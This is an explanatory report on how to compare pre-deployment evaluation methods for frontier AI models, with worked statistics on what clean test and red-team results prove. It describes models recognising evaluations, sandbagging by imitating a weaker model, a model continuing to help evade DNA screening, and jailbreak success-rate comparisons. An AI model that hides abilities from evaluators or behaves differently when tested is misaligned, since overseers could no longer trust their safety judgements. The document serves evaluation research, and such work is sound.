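# How to compare pre-deployment evaluation methods for frontier AI models

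## The evaluation methods and the criteria for comparing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing one, a developer tests it, and usually lets some outside bodies test it too, to find out what the model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. An evaluation method is any procedure that produces evidence on one of these points. Some methods are lists of questions marked by a computer. Others are experiments in which volunteers attempt a piece of laboratory work with and without the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports that evaluations differ widely in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they produce. Quick automated tests often give an incomplete picture, and more thorough methods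 need human experts and more time.

### Verification, validation and proof

Engineers verify a system by comparing it with its specification, and validate it by establishing whether it does what people need, safely, in real use. A system can meet its specification and still fail validation.

For example, companies that synthesize DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade that screening. In some runs, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. This behavior would have passed under a specification that only forbade work on dangerous sequences, but it fails validation because, as SecureBio warned, the help could still carry over to harmful inputs.

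The most demanding form of verification is a formal proof that a system has some property on every possible input. Such a proof is conceivable because an AI model is a mathematical function. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) considered it as one way to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They found that existing proofs about neural networks covered only simple settings, and they knew of no formal property that would give a complete reason to trust a model if it were proved.

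The second obstacle is harder to remove. Better theorem-proving software would not be enough, because nobody has written a claim like "gives no meaningful help to a would-be poisoner" as a formula about a network's parameters that the software could try to prove. Even a correct proof would rest on assumptions about the world outside the model, and Clymer and colleagues expected those assumptions to be the proof's weakest point.

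Evaluators therefore fall back on sampling. They run the model on some inputs and draw conclusions about the rest, so their evidence is statistical, and a few hundred trials without a failure don't rule out rarer failures. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways this inference can go wrong. One is a black swan, a failure too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear among the far larger number of inputs from users. The other is distribution shift, a systematic difference between test conditions and real use. For example, a model may resist the few people its developer pays to attack it but fail under the much larger effort the public makes after release.

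### Seven families of method

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or prompts scored in the same way for every model. The tester needs little more access than a paying customer has. A recent example is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, on which Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, and the best model reached about 67%. Scale withholds the data because models overfit to tests that circulate widely.

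A score means little without a baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excluded refused questions when calculating the model's score. The 61% therefore measures what the model knows, and a member of the public using the released product, with its safeguards on, would get fewer correct answers.

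An agent task gives the model a goal, some tools and a contained environment, and lets it act over many steps. The tester gets a record of what the model did and whether it reached the goal. The hardest public example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built for hacking tests. According to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute did not deliberately plant a route into the network, so a model had to discover one. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Most such tests need this kind of access, with a contained place to run the model and a version that will not refuse the task.

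According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute stressed that even these results show only the minimum that the models can do. A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that testers did too little to bring it out, a problem known as poor elicitation.

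Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. It takes attackers' time and ingenuity and produces a collection of attacks that worked, but gives much less information about how often users would stumble on them. To test safeguards, the attackers need the product as customers will receive it. SecureBio had virologists question GPT-6.2 Astra by hand. OpenAI also uses software attackers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes setting teams of its strongest models to break out of its own training environment and reach the live internet. If the attackers find nothing, that is some evidence that the model is safe, though Clymer and colleagues treat such a result as necessary but not sufficient.

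An uplift trial compares what people achieve with the model and without it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of novices who work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. A question set such as DualChem has no group working unaided, so it cannot measure uplift in this sense, although its makers use the word. The organisers of an uplift trial need recruits, a safe stand-in for the dangerous task, and a version of the model that stays the same until the trial ends.

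An alignment audit examines how a model behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. The auditors stage situations, or replay records of real work, and count how often the model breaks a rule or misleads its user. It helps them to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with that model, covers whether the model respects warnings, whether it declines to exploit a honeypot (a planted temptation), and how it behaves towards a user when its search tool is broken. The UK institute and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also contributed alignment tests.

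A model may notice that it is being tested, which is a bigger weakness for audits than for question sets. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. OpenAI also found that the two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. If the newer model recognises tests more often, similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models will behave similarly after release.

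Interpretability methods examine the computation that produces a model's answers rather than the answers themselves. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that detects whether a given concept is present in the model's internal activity. They can also alter that activity and observe the effect. Clymer and colleagues imagine finding the internal variable that represents the model's belief about whether it is safe to misbehave, increasing it, and watching whether bad behaviour follows. These methods require access to the model's parameters and internal activity, which developers rarely give to outsiders. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues judged the available probes too coarse to rule out dangerous reasoning.

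Some tests use a modified copy of the model. In the simplest version, the developer removes the safeguards. SecureBio received a "railfree" variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with none of its biological safeguards, and measured a score of 69.8% on evading DNA synthesis screening. A more laborious version uses fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data to change a model's behaviour or skills. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red teamers carry out a task themselves, train the model on records of how they did it, and then test it again. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability, whereas an untrained model that fails might have the ability without showing it. Even after training, a failing model might still have the ability, because the training may have failed for technical reasons, the demonstrations may have been too few, or the model might be able to do the task in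 a way the demonstrators never used. The tester needs either the model's parameters or a developer willing to do the training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so any user can produce derivative models that no evaluator has seen.

Developers seldom use any of these methods alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of combining them into a judgement about danger:

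- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new one is weaker across the board, the developer may stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts believe stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory procedures.
- A threat simulation assessment runs large parts of an attack from end to end, often as an uplift trial, and so does not depend on the experts having picked the right bottleneck.

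The methods run roughly from cheap to expensive, because an expensive trial is worth running only when a cheaper test has not ruled out the danger. In practice, developers often run several methods in parallel.

### Who tests before release, and for how long

Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI evaluates its models and safeguards at three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release to the public), and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. No outside evaluator has as much access to a model as its developer, or has spent as many months working with it. But a delay also hurts the developer, which is the usual argument for outside evaluation.

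In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department tests frontier models before release. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

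The centre's position has since become less secure. According to a November 2026 Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can no longer use its results to judge its methods. PBS News' version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that officials at the centre now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think the closer tie might bring more money and standing.

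A separate, voluntary federal framework covers tests of AI models' hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed it by August, following an executive order of 2 June. The text was still not public in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and publishes more, but it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and a foreign government. Reports emerged in September 2026 that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities had judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that this policy was reversed a month later. By then the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including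 Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute has this access under voluntary agreements. The same article reports that in September no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

Private and non-profit evaluators cover particular subjects, and SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the pace. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, but only a week with the updated versions, which were closest to the one customers would use.

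The testing window was short but still made a difference. With the separate filtering software switched off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests in the screening-evasion test, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. These dates come from one evaluator and one release, and other testers may get more or less time. But three weeks is enough to run a prepared benchmark and hardly enough to recruit volunteers for an uplift trial, so the time available partly determines which methods are used, regardless of their merits.

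### Where the criteria come from

The field has no standard list of criteria for comparing these methods. The closest thing to a published scorecard comes from Clymer and colleagues, who rated sixteen kinds of safety argument on three scales. Practicality is how close an argument is to being usable; a "strong" rating means a frontier company could do the work within about a year, without fundamental research. Maximum strength is the most confidence the argument could give; a "strong" rating means enough to bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level on its own. Scalability is how capable an AI system can become before the argument stops working. A "moderate" rating already covers systems that can automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy, and a "strong" rating covers systems whose output people can no longer reliably check.

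| Argument rests on | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | strong | strong | weak |
| Written-out reasoning that monitors can read | strong | strong | moderate |
| Testbeds (models with known behaviour) | strong | moderate | strong |
| Interpretability, to catch dangerous plans | weak | strong | strong |
| Formal proof | weak | strong | strong |

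The ratings are the judgement of four people and are not perfectly consistent. For example, the summary rates the practicality of capability evaluations as "strong", but the explanation below it says "moderate - strong". The ratings also apply to arguments, of which a test is only one part. The reasons behind them are still useful. Capability evaluations rate high on strength because a developer can sometimes show a wide margin of safety, as with GPT-2. They rate low on scalability because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, and a test can't show that an ability is absent if the system has it.

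Cybersecurity has reached that point. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold, as thezvi reports, so the case for releasing it now has to rest on safeguards and the model's conduct rather than on a claim that it cannot do harm.

Soon after the scorecard appeared, a critic objected in an online discussion of the paper that a technique could earn "strong" for both practicality and maximum strength without any single version of it deserving both. The critic argued that monitoring a model's written-out reasoning was practical but not yet strong, and that a version that might one day be strong was not yet practical. A reader who saw both marks would wrongly conclude that one or two good layers of protection were enough. The critic also doubted that any of the techniques deserved "strong" if "acceptable" meant a risk of catastrophe below 1%.

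Clymer replied that the strength ratings were upper limits and said he should have made this clearer. The practicality rating, he said, roughly reflected whether anyone could build a moderately strong argument without fundamental research. He agreed that the summary was unclear and suspected that much of the disagreement was about words.

The critic and Clymer also disagreed about how much evidence for safety these techniques could supply. The critic thought that the practical versions might supply between 0.3 bits and 1 bit, while Clymer thought that testbeds alone could supply 2 to 3 bits. Neither had measurements to support their estimate. Evidence of *b* bits multiplies the odds of a claim by 2 to the power *b*. For someone who starts at even odds that a model is safe, 0.3 bits raises the probability from 50% to about 55%, 1 bit raises it to 67%, and 3 bits raises it to 89%. The critic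 was right on the main point, though. Anyone comparing methods should rate the version that testers can run now, and score that same version on every criterion.

### Eight criteria

The criteria below extend those of Clymer and colleagues with considerations from the Frontier Model Forum and from the recent practice of evaluators.

| Criterion | Definition | Nearest source |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | How far a result should move a careful reader's estimate of the risk | Clymer and colleagues; Frontier Model Forum |
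| Validity | The degree to which a test measures what testers take its result to show | Frontier Model Forum |
| Coverage | The share of relevant harms, users and situations that a method examines | Clymer and colleagues, on the threats that red teams miss |
| Scalability | How a method's cost and reliability change with more models, more tasks or stronger models | Clymer and colleagues, for stronger models only |
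| Learning curve | How quickly results improve with more effort | No counterpart in either work |
| Ability to find known faults | How often a method detects a fault that someone planted on purpose | Clymer and colleagues, on testbeds |
| Access required | What the developer must hand over before the test can begin | SecureBio; The Decoder |
| Survival under modification | How long a result stays true once someone changes the model | Clymer and colleagues, on changes after release |

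Practicality is not on the list because it covers several problems that can occur separately. A method may be unusable because it costs too much, because the developer will not share the model's parameters, or because nobody has yet learned to run it well, and each problem needs a different response.

People use "learning curve" for three different relationships. One is the capability curve, which plots the tested model's measured performance against the computing budget it may use during the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget. A tester who had stopped every run at five hours would have recorded no solutions and might have called the network secure.

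The fine-tuning curve plots a model's performance on a task against the amount of fine-tuning data or compute. If the curve is steep, a little fine-tuning is enough to give a derivative model a skill the original lacked, so an evaluation of the original soon goes out of date.

The evaluator learning curve describes how the cost and quality of an evaluation change as the testers gain experience. SecureBio could see that a refusal rate of 2.1% was alarming because earlier models had refused every request on the same benchmark. A newcomer with the same software would have had no such comparison. A steep evaluator learning curve is welcome because it makes the next evaluation cheaper or better, whereas a steep capability curve is a warning that a test with a small budget has understated what the model can do.

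## Working out how much a test result can prove

How much a result proves depends on the claim it is meant to support, so anyone comparing evaluation methods should first write down that claim. Most claims about a new model take one of three forms: the model can do a certain task, it cannot do that task, or it causes a certain harm less often than a stated rate.

One success, if it is real, proves that a model can do a task, as when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network. If a procedure has a 1% chance of falsely reporting a success, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100.

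A failure is much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, that the model cannot do X. That claim covers every prompt, tool and training method anyone might try, and a failed run rules out only one combination of them. For a claim about how often the model does X, successes and failures are both evidence, but of different strengths, which an evaluator can calculate before running the test.

### Claims that a model cannot do something

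Developers often want to argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the strict form of this "inability argument", which is that the model could not carry out the dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests cannot establish this because they set only a lower bound on what a model can do. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug, on a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Then a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the bugs on a single attempt and all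 of them when it could try several times. The first result had understated what the model could do by a factor of 20, and evaluators have no principled way to tell whether the next improvement in scaffolding will show that their own result was similarly low.

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a formal version of the lower-bound argument that covers this case. If a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, it can ignore any finer distinctions it notices and answer as a weaker model would, and its answers will not reveal that it is doing so. But a model that misses a distinction the evaluator draws must treat both inputs alike, and a thorough evaluator will notice. Behavioural tests can therefore expose a weakness but not a well-hidden strength. The theorem is about what a model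 can distinguish, which is necessary but not sufficient for a skill. It also assumes that the model can work out a perfect imitation, whereas a real model might make mistakes.

The best reply accepts the argument but makes a narrower claim about what particular attackers could do with a model. According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a developer can estimate this by having a red team stand in for those attackers. If the red team is larger and more skilled than the attackers, its failure is good evidence that they would fail too. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. When somebody publishes a better way of prompting or scaffolding models, both groups can read about it.

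This bound holds only while the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed, so the developer has to repeat the exercise as techniques improve. The bound also depends on keeping the model's parameters secure. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a red team that represents the whole machine-learning research community, which is roughly what an open-weight release would require.

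Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this. They accept that tests could in principle bound the risk of misuse, provided evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. Evaluators might have this advantage if they have a version of the model without safety training, or if they can fine-tune the model and the public cannot. But Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall short of this standard, and that evaluators may never match a well-funded state.

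The deeper disagreement is about models that act on their own, because evaluators then have no human attacker to outdo. Redwood Research proposes fine-tuning for this case. If a model does badly because it reasons that it is being tested and should look harmless, then training that rewards good performance should remove that reasoning fairly quickly. *The Elicitation Game* offers some experimental support, since fine-tuning was the only technique it tested that recovered a coding ability researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. But fine-tuning may fail if the model deliberately underperforms only on tasks missing from the training data, such as attacks nobody has discovered yet, or if it is better at the task than the people who write the demonstrations.

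In practice, then, the reply works for misuse of a closed model by attackers weaker than the red team, and gets weaker as models start to exceed human skill. A developer who wants to use it should replace "the model cannot do X" with something like "criminals without specialist training, using this version through our website, cannot do X with six months of effort". A reader can check a claim like that against the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend three assumptions behind it:

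- The evaluators considered every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the real one.
- The evaluators brought out enough of the model's ability.

Some evaluators add a safety margin. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) matches the effort spent on elicitation to the skill of the expected attacker, then sets the danger threshold low enough that a model scoring below it would not be dangerous even if it performed somewhat better in the real world. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) also recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a margin. This is sensible, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score 14-fold, and few developers would leave a margin that wide.

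All of these arguments also depend on a test that the model fails, and such tests are running out. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, as a human baseline, would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. The post predicts that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities.

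### How far a clean result shifts the odds

Claims about rates are easier to handle because probability theory gives the strength of the evidence directly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets out the calculation for a test in which nothing went wrong, the result that developers most like to report.

The evaluator compares two hypotheses: the model is unsafe, or it is acceptable. If it is unsafe, it gives a harmful output on a share *p* of prompts. If it is acceptable, it does so on a smaller share, *rp*, where *r* is between 0 and 1. With *r* = 0.5, an acceptable model gives harmful outputs half as often as an unsafe one. The evaluator tries *n* prompts and sees no harmful outputs.

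An unsafe model gets through one prompt cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent prompts with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For an acceptable model the probability is (1 − *rp*) to the power *n*. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

LR = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

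AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose an unsafe model would respond harmfully to 1% of such prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.07, which lowers a 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the ratio is 0.77, and the same result lowers the probability only to 44%.

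To find how many prompts a test needs, let *t* be the largest likelihood ratio the evaluator will accept. With *t* = 0.5, for instance, a clean result must at least halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Setting the ratio equal to *t* and taking natural logarithms gives

n = ln t / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]

For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 1 − *rp* is close to −*rp*. The denominator is then about −*p*(1 − *r*), so

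n ≈ −ln t / (p(1 − r))

At a harm rate of 1% and *r* = 0.5, halving the odds takes 139 prompts by the approximation and 138 by the exact formula. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 prompts.

An evaluator might ask a different question: how many prompts are enough that an unsafe model would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all? That calculation involves only the unsafe model, and at a harm rate of 1% the answer is 299. Kaur works out both kinds of requirement for rarer harms, again with *r* = 0.5:

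| What a clean result must do | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of coming from an unsafe model | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts. AdvBench has enough prompts for the first three rows at 1%, but for none of them at 0.1%.

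An evaluator can choose *t* by comparing the harm from the two possible errors. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would do *L* times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release then makes sense once the odds that the model is unsafe fall to 1/*L*. If the odds before the test were *O*, the test has to produce a ratio of *t* = 1/(*LO*). With even odds and an unsafe release 100 times as harmful as a delay, *t* is 0.01, so the bottom row of the table applies.

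An evaluator who plans for a clean result should also ask how likely one is. An acceptable model with a harm rate of 0.5% would produce no harmful outputs on 520 prompts only about 7% of the time. It is more likely to produce a few, and these do not always count against it. An unsafe model with a 1% rate would produce about five in 520 prompts, so a single harmful output is still evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.15. At a harm rate of 0.1%, however, a single harmful output multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54. Kaur emphasises that at 1% a clean run is 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results are evidence that the model is safe.

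Kaur doesn't claim that the mathematics is new. The calculation is a special case of the zero-numerator bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983 to explain what to conclude when none of *n* patients had been harmed. The bound gives the "rule of three": after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/*n*. With zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A developer can always report this limit because, unlike the larger claims, it doesn't require a guess about *p* or *r*. The harm rates in the table are assumptions, and nobody has good measurements for the most serious harms.

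### Related prompts and very rare harms

The formulas treat every prompt as an independent trial, but benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Survey statisticians make an approximate correction for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between responses within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. That is just enough to halve the odds at a harm rate of 1%, and about half the number needed to meet the 5% standard.

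Repeated answers to one prompt raise a similar problem. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn a harmful response. Kaur calculates from this that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts would draw one. The share of answers that are harmful is closer to what users experience, but nobody outside Anthropic can work it out for this test, because the company didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

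A claim that "harm is rarer than *p*" has to specify whether *p* is a share of prompts or of answers, because the two can be very different. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of them got at least one harmful answer. Two of the models also swapped places in the safety ranking after 1,000 answers per request.

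For very rare harms, the number of prompts needed becomes the obstacle. Kaur assumes that an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If so, no clean benchmark can even halve the odds once the harm rate is below about 0.0014%, and the field should look for other evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

The ceiling of 100,000 is a guess about budgets, and OpenAI has already exceeded it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. Before examining the live traffic for GPT-5.4, they registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of it, and their search found none. By the rule of three, about 100,000 clean conversations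 would support such a limit, if the software checking them missed nothing. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

Evaluators can also use importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer runs. They draw more of the cases likely to fail, then give each failure less weight to correct for the oversampling. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that plain sampling needs about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error a tenth that size. On school mathematics problems, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, because the failures clustered. On one problem template, for example, 82% of one model's errors involved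 the fraction 2/7.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, but only with access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do without that access and need as few as 200 test runs. They measured wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers, and their probabilities apply to prompts that their own software generates, not to what users type.

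These methods weaken Kaur's conclusion for harms that testers can provoke at least occasionally, but they help much less with a harm that nobody has managed to produce. Kim and colleagues' procedure uses the failures already found to guide its search, and they excluded combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. None of the three studies measured a catastrophic harm.

### What a red team's failure is worth

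A red team looks for harmful outputs instead of waiting for them to turn up, so *p* is the wrong number to use. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with two success rates. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the red team's procedure produces a harmful result when the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so when the model is acceptable. *q*₀ is rarely zero, since a determined attacker can get something objectionable out of almost any model, and the scoring may count harmless answers as harmful. If the red team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

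Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a model, the likelihood ratio for that model being unsafe is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. This is 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, enough to lower the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 10%. A benchmark on which an unsafe model fails 0.1% of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

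Now suppose that another team also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but succeeds against 90% of acceptable ones too. The ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.1, which is 1, so its failures provide no evidence about whether a model is safe, and neither do its successes. If its success rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, five separate failures provide a total of 2.92 bits, less than one failure by the team that succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models. These rates are invented, but real red teams are also useful only to the extent that they perform differently on safe and unsafe models.

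Evaluators can easily overstate this evidence by counting each prompt as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again without the first person's notes. Evaluators also have to measure the two rates by trying the red team on a model known to have the fault and on one known to be acceptable. According to Kaur, developers often build models known to have a fault but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much a red team's failure to find a fault proves.

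*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that a deliberate search can also find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

### Comparing attack success rates

Despite this, researchers routinely use attack success rates to rank models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often does not support these rankings. They hold that two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

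Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak a model (get round its safety training). One method had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method got 392 answers per request and was counted as successful if the best one was harmful, while the second got only one answer. With 392 tries, even an attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

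They then tested how often repetition alone would produce a harmful answer. They sent 160 requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different software to judge the answers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the sophisticated methods added little beyond repetition.

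Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about safety.

The software that decides whether an attack succeeded makes mistakes too, and it may make different mistakes on different models. If *α* is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

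(share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of real failures flagged) × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally safe models and still make one look much safer. For example, if attackers succeed half the time against both models, and the judge flags 90% of real successes and 30% of real failures on the first, the measured success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. In a similar real case, two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models.

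Red teaming can still find faults despite these problems, as Chouldechova and colleagues say. Counting the best of many tries can also be reasonable, since a real attacker can usually try again. To compare two models, an evaluator should decide how many tries such an attacker would get, allow that many on each model, and have people check a separate sample of the judge's decisions for each.

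## Checking that a method measures the real risk

An attack success rate can be accurate and still be a poor guide to harm outside the test. The same is true of exam scores, expert ratings and trial results, so evaluators also have to check validity, or whether the test measures the right thing. They can name the harm and the path that leads to it, identify which part of that path the test represents, and then look for evidence that the score predicts the outcome. Biology is a good example because researchers have tested much the same skills with exam questions, computer tasks and laboratory work.

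### From the harm to the test

"Biological risk" is too vague to test. A testable version is that someone without laboratory training, helped by an AI model, makes a virus and causes an outbreak. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which describes testing done for Amazon on an unreleased model, defines the risk more exactly. The attack must aim at 100 or more casualties, and the imagined biological attacker has passed at least one relevant college course but has not finished a degree in the field. The paper divides the attack into stages: acquiring resources, producing the agent, turning it into a weapon, deploying it, and avoiding injury and detection.

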